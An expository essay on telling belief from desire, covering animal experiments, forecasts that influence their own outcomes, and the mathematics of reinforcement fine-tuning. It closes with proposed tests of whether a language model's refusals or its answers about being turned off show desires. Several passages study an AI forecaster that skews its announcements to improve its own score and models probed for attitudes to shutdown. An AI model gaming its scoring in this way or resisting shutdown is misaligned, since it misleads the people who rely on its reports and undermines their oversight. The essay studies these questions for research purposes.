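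For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If a chick walked 10 cm towards the cup, the cup moved 20 cm away, and the gap grew by 10 cm. To reach the food, the chick had to walk away from it, so that the cup would catch up from behind. For the other half, the control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so walking 10 cm towards it closed the gap by 5 cm. They also faced a strange moving cup, but they could still reach it by walking towards it. In each half, only the cup moved for ten chicks, and the whole visible environment moved with it for the other ten.

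Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food on each trial.

| What moved | Successful trials when the cup moved half as far as the chick | Successful trials when the cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The whole visible environment | 94% | 22% |

Most of the chicks that had to walk away from the food kept chasing it. When Hershberger turned off the motor on the last day, chicks from every group reached the food on at least 96% of trials, so they had not been too weak or frightened to reach it.

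One chick did much better than the rest of its group, failing only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways along the runway with its head up, looking at a piece of shiny tape above the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was in front of it. When it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup like the others. It seems to have succeeded by not looking at the food, and it never learned to approach food by walking away from it.

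In Hershberger's view, a chick intends to see the food grow larger, and its legs automatically work to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. A thermostat controls temperature in a similar way. If someone rewired a thermostat so that the heater came on when the room was too hot, the room would keep getting hotter, and the runway had much the same effect on the chick. On this interpretation, the chick has something like a desire to be at the food, but it has no belief about how walking gets it there that experience could change. An experimenter therefore needs separate tests for desire and belief.

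### A criterion for belief and a criterion for desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed such tests in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They argued that beliefs and desires explain an animal's action only if the animal acts because it believes the action will cause some outcome and because it wants that outcome. Their belief criterion requires the behaviour to depend on the causal link between action and outcome, so the animal should change its behaviour if the experimenter changes that link. Their desire criterion requires the behaviour to depend on the present value of the outcome, so the animal should stop the action if it no longer wants what the action produces. In the coin example, the experimenter likewise changed the chances and the payments separately to test for belief and desire.

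By the belief criterion, a chick's approach to food is not an intentional action, because the chick keeps approaching even when this drives the food away. A rat's lever press is a better candidate for an intentional action. Psychologists test the link between pressing and reward with a procedure called contingency degradation. Suppose a thirsty rat gets a drink with a probability of 0.05 in each second in which it presses, and otherwise gets nothing. The experimenter then starts to give free drinks, with the same probability, in each second in which the rat does not press. A drink follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a drink more likely. In a 20-minute session, the rat will get about 60 drinks whatever it does.

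A rat that presses a lever merely because water has often followed presses has no reason to stop when water becomes just as likely without a press. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, tested thirsty rats this way, and they pressed much less once free water was as likely as earned water. However, they may have been less thirsty, or too busy drinking to press. Dickinson and Mulatero (1989), in *Reinforcer Specificity of the Suppression of Instrumental Performance*, addressed this by training rats to perform two actions for two different rewards and then giving one of the rewards for free. The rats reduced the action that earned that reward more than the other action, which a general loss of appetite would not explain.

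The test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, without letting the rats press the lever, they made them ill after eating such pellets until the rats refused them. When these rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats whose pellets had kept their value. It was essential that the lever delivered no pellets during this last test, because otherwise a rat could have learned from the bad pellets to stop pressing, even if it pressed purely out of habit. To press less without that feedback, a rat has to combine what it learned at the lever with what it learned later about the pellets.

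The value of an outcome can also go up. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats with free access to water to press a lever for a flavoured, sugary drink. Before the test, the experimenters made half of the rats thirsty by withholding water for 22.5 hours. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously tasted the drink while thirsty, and not in those that had tasted it only when they had plenty of water. Each group had only seven rats, but the difference was statistically significant.

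The experimenters then turned the rewards back on, and both thirsty groups pressed at a similar, higher rate. The drink was therefore just as rewarding for the rats that had pressed less before, but they had not yet learned how good it was when they were thirsty. In a second experiment, rats had two levers for two different drinks, and when thirsty they favoured the lever for the drink they had earlier tasted while thirsty. Thirst affects an action through the value the animal has learned to give the outcome when thirsty, rather than simply energising whatever the animal has learned to do.

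This makes it easy to miss a desire. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, sees no change in an action that earns sugar solution, and concludes that the rats do not act on a desire for it. That conclusion would be a mistake if the rats had never had the solution when they were thirsty. A researcher who tells an AI system that its reward is now worthless also has to check that this has changed how much the system values the reward.

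### When an action becomes a habit

An action may pass the test early in training and fail it later. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. After he made the pellets unattractive, the 100-reward rats pressed less, but the 500-reward rats kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the action without any thought of the outcome.

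Habits are also learned through reward. The rats with 500 rewards learned to press because pressing brought pellets, and someone who knew only their training would expect them to want pellets more than the other rats did. Devaluation shows that what trained a behaviour can differ from what now drives it. The amount of training doesn't reliably show whether a behaviour is a habit, either. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried in five experiments to produce habits in people by training them for longer, and failed each time.

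### Objections to the criteria

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that Hershberger's chicks did sometimes get food. If approaching the cup seemed to work on about 30% of trials, a chick might reasonably go on believing that approach leads to food. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson point to the order of events during omission training, using a record of one pigeon's pecks at a light over 40 trials. At first the pigeon pecked all the time and got no food, so the light no longer signalled food and the pecking died out. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice. If it had been pecking because it believed that pecking produces food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, not brought the pecking back.

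Some of the chicks also got worse after they had improved. In the group for which only the cup retreated, every chick first learned to reach the food and later went back to chasing it. Hershberger had a different explanation: he thought these chicks had learned to walk to the tape that marked the right place, then started turning towards the food too early, and ended up with two competing goals. The pigeon's record is better evidence against Allen and Bekoff's suggestion, because the pigeon had no second place to go to.

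Allen and Bekoff also argued that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation, because when an animal fails to respond to a change in the outcome's value, the experimenter can always say that the animal wanted something else. A single bet raises the same difficulty, and Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the same point about animals. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, and defend their criteria as useful rather than conclusive. They worry more about attributing beliefs and desires too readily, as people do when they see a purpose in a sunflower turning towards the sun. Anyone who believes that animals really have beliefs and desires ought to be able to say what evidence would count against that view.

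A further objection is that a belief may affect behaviour without any reasoning from means to end. A bee may have an accurate map of its surroundings but not use it in a way that would pass Heyes and Dickinson's tests. They ask how anyone could then know that the map represents anything for the bee and not just for the scientist. Evolution can make automatic behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so a test has to put the animal where its actions no longer have their usual effects. This is a good reason to use strange environments, but failing in one doesn't show that an animal has no beliefs. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have reasons for acting that apply only in particular contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". A chick may be unable to learn that walking away from food brings it closer and still act for reasons in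 other situations.

Passing both tests would also not convince everyone that an animal has beliefs. Starzak and Newen explain in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that some philosophers hold that a creature without language cannot have beliefs, while others think that animals could have an inner "language of thought". Lever pressing cannot settle that dispute, because the tests show whether behaviour depends on an action's effects and their value, and people on either side can accept that it does.

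### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster can also affect the thing it forecasts. Suppose a website announces every week the probability *p* that a certain restaurant will fill up on Saturday. People like busy restaurants, so the restaurant fills up with probability 0.2 + 0.7*p*. The chance is 20% if the website announces 0 and 90% if it announces 1.

Imagine that a programmer retrains the website's forecaster on the revealed outcomes, each time correcting the forecast to match how often the restaurant has recently filled up. If the forecaster starts at 0.1, the restaurant fills up on 27% of Saturdays, so the programmer corrects the forecast to 0.27. But announcing 0.27 raises the chance to 0.389, and the forecast has to move again. It comes to rest only where the announcement equals the chance that it produces:

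*p* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*, so 0.3*p* = 0.2 and *p* = 2/3.

Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from 2/3 by 0.7, so a forecast that began at 0.1 reaches about 0.65 after ten rounds. At 2/3 the forecast is accurate, and its expected Brier score (average squared error) is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.222.

Another forecaster might choose its announcement to make the Brier score as low as possible, taking its own influence into account. For this forecaster, the expected score is

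(0.2 + 0.7*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.8 − 0.7*p*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.3*p* − 0.4*p*².

Because the squared term is negative, the curve is shaped like a hill, and its lowest points are at the two ends.

| Announcement | Chance that the restaurant fills up | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.375 | 0.4625 | 0.256 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The best announcement is 1. It is inaccurate, since the true chance is then only 0.9, but it lowers the score to 0.1 by making the outcome much easier to predict. Announcing 0 also gives a better score than the accurate forecast. A forecaster that lowers its score in small steps might end up at 0, because from any starting point below 0.375, moving towards 0 lowers the score.

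Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) defined these two results in general terms in *Performative Prediction*. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes that the first one produces. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it produces itself. Here 2/3 is stable and 1 is optimal. They also proved that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if forecasts influence outcomes weakly enough compared with how steeply the loss curves. For the Brier score in this example, the condition is that raising the announcement by some amount raises the chance by less than that amount. The condition is met because the chance rises by only 0.7 times as much as the announcement.

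Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, studied proper scoring rules for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. They showed that the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after announcing it. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, one can design a scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to accurate as one likes. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

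Both forecasters influence whether the restaurant fills up. The retrained forecaster announces 2/3, which makes the restaurant more than three times as likely to fill up as an announcement of 0 would. But the retraining never takes this influence into account, so the forecast follows the outcomes. A predictor whose prediction helps make itself true is therefore not necessarily trying to make it true, and the influence alone is no evidence that it is.

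The animal tests can distinguish the two forecasters. The website could change the link between action and outcome by publishing "2/3" every week, whatever the forecaster says. The restaurant would then fill up two-thirds of the time. The retrained forecaster would stay at 2/3, while the one that had been using its influence would do best to come down from 1 to 2/3, because exaggerating would no longer make the outcome more predictable. A rival restaurant could change the value of the outcome by paying the forecaster 1 for every Saturday with empty tables, minus the Brier score. Announcing 0 would then earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, compared with 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for announcing 1. A forecaster that acts for the payment should switch to 0, and the retrained one should stay at 2/3.

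Even switching from one proper scoring rule to another now changes the best forecast for a forecaster that uses its influence. Under log loss, a forecast of 1 risks an infinite penalty, so this forecaster does best to announce about 0.96, which gives the restaurant a true chance of 0.87. The retrained forecaster still settles at 2/3. As with the coin, a slow change may only be one habit replacing another. A forecaster may have learned by trial and error to announce 1 without representing the effect on diners, and it would then keep announcing 1 for some time after the website stopped publishing its forecasts.

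### Is a desire only a stubborn prediction?

Predictive processing theories of the brain treat a desire as a kind of prediction, which threatens the distinction between responding to an expected outcome and acting to bring it about. A robot built to shake hands illustrates the idea. It starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go and corrects that expectation as the other person's hand moves. A single parameter sets how much it corrects. If the parameter is low, the robot keeps to the handshake it expected, and its grip is firm and forceful. If the parameter is high, the robot adapts completely, and its handshake is limp.

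Suppose the robot expects the hands to rise 10 cm, but the person lifts only 4 cm. With the parameter at 0, the robot still expects 10 cm and pushes up the remaining 6 cm. At 1, it changes its expectation to 4 cm and doesn't push. At 0.5, it expects 7 cm and pushes up 3 cm. The same stored number works like a belief when the robot revises it to match the person's movement, and like a desire when the robot pushes to reach it. On this view, belief and desire might be two ends of a scale.

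The example gives this view less support than it seems to. To push up by 6 cm, the robot needs both its target of 10 cm and a reading that the hands are at 4 cm. The parameter determines what happens to the target, but the reading has to follow the evidence even when the target does not. A defender could answer that the reading is only a raw sensor signal and hardly counts as a belief. That may be right for a robot this simple. Yon and colleagues argue that this answer fails for people, who can track an unexpected disturbance to a reaching movement and correct for it while still pursuing their goal. They accept that some levels of the brain may not separate belief from desire, but deny that this is true of every level.

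Some people seem to expect one thing and want another. Someone with a drug addiction may expect no pleasure from the drug and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

Devaluation creates a further difficulty for the idea that desires are predictions. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe an argument by the philosopher Colin Klein about a person whose prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" makes her drink. If she has to go without water for a day, she must not take this as evidence against the prediction, or she would stop looking for water. But she has to give the prediction up as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated. She must therefore keep the prediction despite ordinary evidence that it is false, yet drop it when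 she learns that fulfilling it would be bad. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need one for every other way water might become undesirable. If her desires are separate from her predictions, she can stop wanting the water without changing her beliefs about it. The rats that stopped pressing for pellets that had made them ill did something similar.

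Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, replies that desires are predictions about what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. Such a prediction concerns a possible future, so it doesn't have to conflict with the evidence about where one's hand is now. This accounts for reaching for something, but it doesn't explain why a person acts on one of these predictions and not another, since she can predict equally well what would happen if she drank the water or poured it away. Clark answers that the predictions differ in weight. But a weight that goes up for good outcomes and down for bad ones, whatever their probability, functions as a desire.

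Junker and colleagues think the theory has split in two. In the older version, an agent has fixed, optimistic expectations that its needs will be met, and acts to make them true. In the newer one, the agent estimates what state the world is in, then compares courses of action by how much uncertainty they would remove and how likely they are to lead to outcomes it prefers. Such an agent can believe it is in one state while preferring another. Its designers may still describe those preferences as predictions, but an experimenter could change either the preferences or the agent's estimate of the world without changing the other.

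## What does reinforcement fine-tuning change in a language model?

Next-token training makes existing text more probable, and reinforcement fine-tuning makes a model's own well-rewarded answers more probable. The two procedures are mathematically similar, and some researchers conclude that a model fine-tuned on reward is still a predictor, though of something other than ordinary text.

### Two ways to adjust the weights

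Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a model gives to a token *y*, and let ∇ stand for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. For each revealed token *t*, next-token training moves the weights a small step along

∇ ln *p*(*t*).

In a policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement fine-tuning, the model picks a token *y* at random according to its own probabilities. The token earns a reward *r*(*y*), and the weights move along

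*r*(*y*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*).

A reward of 2 moves them twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them where they are. The average step, over all the tokens that the model might pick, is

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*).

Suppose the reward is 1 if the model's token matches the revealed token and 0 if it doesn't. Every term except the one for *t* then disappears, which leaves

*p*(*t*) ∇ ln *p*(*t*).

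This is the next-token step multiplied by the model's probability for the revealed token. The extra factor appears because the model gets the reward only when it picks *t*. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation starting from training on example answers, which it shows is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a match, divided by the model's probability of producing the answer.

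If a question always has the same right answer, both methods push that answer's probability towards 1, and the extra factor affects only how fast. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the difference as maximising the probability of success versus maximising its logarithm. Maximising the logarithm gives more weight to hard questions. It multiplies the push from a question the model gets right 1% of the time by 100, and the push from one it gets right half the time by only 2.

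When a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the right answer varies from toss to toss even though the context is the same, and the two methods train the model toward different probabilities. Suppose the model's probability for heads, *p*, depends on a score that can rise or fall without limit. Next-token training raises the score in proportion to 1 − *p* after heads and lowers it in proportion to *p* after tails. The average change is therefore proportional to 0.7(1 − *p*) − 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − *p*, so *p* settles at 0.7. Rewarding the model for matching the toss multiplies the change after heads by *p* and the change after tails by 1 − *p*. The average change is then proportional to 0.4*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, so *p* keeps rising toward 1.

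| Model's probability for heads | Average push from next-token training | Average push from reward for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.084 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | +0.036 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.004 |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, next-token training moves the model's probability for heads to 0.7, where frequent small increases after heads balance rare large decreases after tails. Under reward training, the decreases after tails get smaller as the model says "tails" less often. They never balance the increases, so the probability for heads keeps rising towards 1.

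A small change in how the rewards are averaged can move this end point. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* has the model answer each question several times and averages over only the successful answers, instead of all of them as the ordinary method does. If the model guessed each toss three times, its probability for heads would settle at about 0.88. As the number of guesses per toss grew, that probability would approach 0.7, so a model trained entirely on reward can end up with an accurate forecast.

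Training on examples can also have the same effect as training for reward. Wu and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss on each token of an example answer by the model's current probability for that token, to cancel the division they had found. This raised one small model's average score on five mathematics tests from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary training on the same examples raised it to 18.0%. In *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out that if each round of this training reaches its own optimum, it multiplies the model's probability for each token by that token's frequency in the data, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If 70% of the tosses are heads, a model that starts at 0.5 for heads would go to 0.7, then 0.84, and reach 0.99 after five rounds. It would eventually always say "heads", as the rewarded system does, although it had learned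 only from revealed tosses.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with rewards for predicting text. The model wrote out some reasoning, guessed the next token of a mathematical text, and earned a reward of 1 if the guess was right. After training, it guessed 45.1% of tokens correctly on an easy test set and 23.8% on a hard one, compared with 41.6% and 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted without reasoning. A model can score well on these tests by always naming the most likely token, so the scores don't show whether its probabilities for the other tokens are still accurate.

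The two updates match closely only for one token at a time. As *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out, training on examples always takes the earlier tokens from the example text, even if one describes the next token as the model's own choice. In ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, the model continues from tokens it picked itself. If it had to reproduce a 100-token example to earn the reward, and gave each token a probability of 0.9, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. A useful reward therefore has to be given for any answer that completes the task, so training can raise the probability of answers that nobody has written.

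### The effect of a KL penalty

Training a language model only to maximize reward can ruin it, because if one answer gets a higher reward than every other, the best policy is to give that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even if the reward perfectly captured what people prefer. Developers often prevent it with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with.

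Let *s*(*x*) be the starting model's probability for a complete answer *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability after fine-tuning. The penalty is a number β times the average of ln(*p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)) over the tuned model's answers, so training tries to maximise

Σ *p*(*x*) [*r*(*x*) − β ln(*p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*))].

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

*w*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*x*) = β ln(*w*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)) + β ln *Z*. Putting this into the first formula turns the quantity to maximise into

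β ln *Z* − β Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*w*(*x*)).

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between *p* and *w*, which is never negative and is zero only if *p* and *w* are the same. The best policy is therefore *w*, the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, so the result also covers systems that take many steps before earning a reward.

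Suppose a model initially says "heads" with probability 0.7, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The expected rewards are 0.7 for "heads" and 0.3 for "tails". At β = 1, the weights are 0.7 × exp(0.7) = 1.410 for "heads" and 0.3 × exp(0.3) = 0.405 for "tails", so the new probability of "heads" is 1.410/1.815 = 0.777. At β = 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the probability of "heads" rises to 0.992. If a correct "tails" earns 5 instead, its expected reward rises to 1.5 and the model shifts toward "tails".

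| Strength of the penalty | Probability of "heads" if correct answers earn 1 / 1 | Probability of "heads" if correct answers earn 1 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| β = 1 | 0.777 | 0.512 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.0008 |

At β = 1, the tuned model's output of 0.777 matches neither the coin's frequency nor the choice with the highest expected reward. An observer who saw only this number couldn't work out what the model had originally predicted, because a model that started at 0.5 would also reach 0.777 if the expected rewards differed by 1.25 instead of 0.4. The same difficulty arose with Ann's and Ben's bets, which revealed only the product of a probability and a value. Here, however, someone who has the starting model, the rewards and β can divide out the effect of the reward.

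### Is the tuned model still a predictor?

The formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior, exp(reward/β) serves as the likelihood, and the tuned model approximates the posterior. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) also describes such training as reweighting the starting distribution by estimated reward. On this reading, a tuned chatbot still predicts text, but on the assumption that the answer is a good one.

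Korbak and colleagues support this reading by comparing training methods. Reward training without a KL penalty makes a model's writing repetitive and less fluent. But methods that move a model towards a chosen distribution without reinforcement learning, such as Generative Distributional Control, get results comparable with those of penalised reward training. They conclude that aiming at a distribution explains the success of penalised training better than maximising reward does. They acknowledge that their account is preliminary and doesn't yet explain, for example, why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

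The argument gives engineers a good reason to think of penalised training as aiming at a distribution, but it is less help in deciding whether the tuned model has something like a desire. In the coin example at β = 1, the reward shifts the odds as much as a report of heads that is 1.5 times as likely if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. Raising the reward for "tails" to 5 shifts the odds towards tails instead, although the coin has not changed. The reward can reasonably be called evidence about which answer is good, but not about how the coin will land. A forecaster can check a forecast of the coin against the tosses, whereas the reweighted distribution is only a result of the rewards and β that somebody chose.

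The Bayesian description is also very easy to satisfy. If a tuned model *p* gives some probability to the same answers as the starting model *s*, defining the reward as β ln(*p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)) makes the formula yield exactly *p*. Even a model damaged by a programming error would count as a correct Bayesian update on some reward. The description is testable only if the reward is specified independently, and Armstrong and Mindermann's empty interpretations of human behaviour have the same weakness.

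Some training doesn't fit the formula well. The formula describes a tuned model only where there is a KL penalty, and Dong and colleagues set theirs to zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is sympathetic to the Bayesian reading, reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. If early stopping, rather than a penalty, keeps a model close to its starting point, its final probabilities depend on the path training took and may not match the reweighted distribution.

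Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to the word "just" on different grounds in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which a company first sold as wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children played with it and the company began adjusting it for play. Similarly, a model that developers have optimised to answer questions and give advice has gained a further function, even if it still works by producing one token after another. Their argument is about what a model is for, and someone could accept it and still hold that the model answers questions by predicting how a good assistant would answer them.

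### Taking one's own output as evidence

A predictor of other people's behaviour can go wrong when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells an expert which box has the prize, and the expert opens it. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices and the boxes' contents, but the records leave out what the expert was told.

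The model learns to predict these records perfectly. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box A, it predicts the prize with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in A after the expert opens A is

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1,

because the expert always opens A if the prize is there and never does otherwise.

Now the model has to imitate the expert. It picks box A at random and, since its records contain no case in which an opened box held a frog, predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. But this choice carries no information about the prize. A random chooser opens A half the time wherever the prize is, so the correct calculation is

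(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a delusion. To avoid it, a system has to treat its own choice as an intervention, meaning something it caused and can use as evidence only about what happens afterwards. It can still learn from what it finds in the box.

The same mistake can make a system keep choosing badly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. In one run, a model that took its own choices as evidence picked the same poor machine 19 times out of 20 and won 5 times. When the simulation treated the choices as interventions, the model tried more machines and usually settled on the best one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an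 example from language. A model asked who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and the model goes on as though Maxwell's authorship were established.

Training the model on its own actions and their results corrects the delusion. If a programmer lets the model choose boxes and trains it on what it finds, it will find the prize in half of the boxes it opens, so its best forecast under log loss is 1/2. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had a code of 15 binary switches. Ten of them always had the same setting, but the last five changed from game to game, and only the experts in the training data knew them. They trained a small model on its own attempts, labelling each one a failure if the lock stayed shut. The model's error in predicting whether it had opened the lock, measured as a KL divergence,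 fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The results have to come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's own writing goes back into its training data, learning from it will only confirm the model's mistakes. They suggest another remedy, in which the model acts and an expert then reveals what they would have done. The model learns from the expert's choice, while the record contains the model's own. Rewarding the model for finding the prize would not be enough to correct its forecast. Both boxes give the same reward on average, so a policy gradient doesn't favor either one on average, and it corrects the forecast only if the forecast also affects the reward.

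Training a model on its own actions can also change which actions it takes. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Players who pick at random win 1/8 of their games with three diamonds and 1/4 with an opening heart, so two-thirds of their wins open with a heart. A model that learns from these games and then has to generate a winning one will also open with a heart two-thirds of the time. This choice reflects how random players do after an opening diamond, even though the model itself would go on to play two more diamonds and win.

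If a programmer keeps only the games that the model wins, trains it to predict those, and repeats the procedure, the share of games it opens with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues proved that, in games with a fixed number of rounds, such retraining always leads towards a best possible policy. STaR, a method for training language models, works similarly. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), it discards the model's unrewarded answers and trains the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token objective. The model is trained only to predict text, but it ends up behaving like a reward maximiser because the text is selected by reward.

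### Applying the tests to a language model

A rat eats the pellet it earns, but a language model rewarded during training normally gets no sign of the reward other than slightly different weights. If experimenters raise the reward for "tails" during training, the model's answers change only as updates accumulate, and that change may be only a new habit. Experimenters can avoid this problem by putting the rewards in the text the model reads. They can state the reward for each answer in the prompt, or show the model its score after every answer, and then change the rewards mid-conversation.

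Douglas and colleagues built models in which reward is an input from the start. They trained a small model on every possible game of noughts and crosses, with the result of each game marked in the sequence. When the model went first against a random opponent, it scored 0.57 on average when the input specified no result and 0.71 when it specified a win. An experimenter could set the marker to a loss and test whether the model plays to lose with the same weights. If it does, the marker works more like an instruction than like the model's own desire, because the model pursues whichever result the marker specifies.

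Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed after release, but experimenters can still test whether its beliefs change with the evidence. Ortega and colleagues point out that a system trained on many tasks can adapt to a new one with fixed weights, because its memory of the current task keeps changing. A chatbot's memory is the text in its context, so an experimenter can list a few hundred tosses of an unfamiliar coin in the prompt, ask for the chance of heads, then add tosses with the opposite bias and ask again. This tests one instance, meaning one run of the model together with the text in its context, and any belief it reveals may disappear when the conversation ends. To test the weights, an experimenter can train the model further and compare it before and after, but has to check that the new training hasn't changed its goals along with its beliefs.

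Asking a model what it wants introduces another problem. A chatbot that chooses between "I'm okay with being turned off" and "I'm not okay with being turned off" may be expressing a preference or predicting which answer people expect from an assistant. The experimenter can instead offer a choice that has consequences, designed so that the expected answer differs from the one that achieves the supposed aim. The coin with a high payment for "tails" is such a choice, though the model may still be predicting what an assistant who had read the payments would choose.

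### Two readings of a refusal

Chatbots refuse some requests very consistently. A refusal may come from something like a desire, for example to prevent harm. It may also come from a strong expectation that the assistant in the conversation never helps with such requests, which leads the model to write what that assistant would write.

A model's refusal rate doesn't settle whether to describe it as wanting to refuse or as predicting that the assistant will refuse. Suppose a base model continues a dangerous request with a refusal 5% of the time, and fine-tuning gives a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, with β = 0.1. The odds of a refusal go from 1:19 to exp(10):19, or about 1,160:1, so the tuned model refuses 99.9% of the time. That rate fits both a description of the model as having a strong desire to refuse and a description of it as nearly certain about what the assistant will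 do.

The two readings imply different things about what should change the model's behaviour. An expectation that the assistant will refuse should weaken when the context contains evidence that this particular assistant helps, such as several earlier helpful replies. A desire to prevent harm should depend less on what the assistant has done before and more on what refusing would cause. Suppose a chatbot refuses to say how much of a painkiller is dangerous. If it wants to prevent overdoses, and believes that the person asking is a nurse who needs the figure to treat one, it should answer her. Her reason for asking should make no difference if the chatbot merely expects the assistant never to discuss overdoses.

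A model that keeps refusing after a few contrary examples may still be acting on an expectation. If the odds start at 1,160:1 in favor of refusal, evidence that is ten times as likely to come from a helpful assistant still leaves the model refusing more than 99% of the time. Answering the nurse isn't conclusive evidence of a desire either, because the model may expect the assistant to be someone who cares about preventing overdoses and correctly predict that such a person would help her. The comparison can distinguish a desire from a fixed expectation of refusal, but not from a sufficiently good prediction of a character with that desire, which would produce the same answers.

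## Do a language model's predictions and choices reflect the same beliefs?

A chatbot may say in one conversation that a patient probably has a disease, and in another advise against testing the same patient. It may have a reason, such as the cost of the test, or its advice may not depend on the probability it stated. If both answers come from the same belief, an observer who has seen enough answers of one kind should be able to predict answers of the other kind.

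### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with about four billion weights, to GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent commercial model from OpenAI. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and forecast which of two groups would have the higher average result.

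For every case, they asked the model 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely the event was, and the model answered with a number, one of five probability ranges, or one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, the model chose between two options, such as screening or not screening the patient for kidney disease. One of these 13 gave no guidance on when screening was worthwhile, and the other 12 each gave different instructions about it. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

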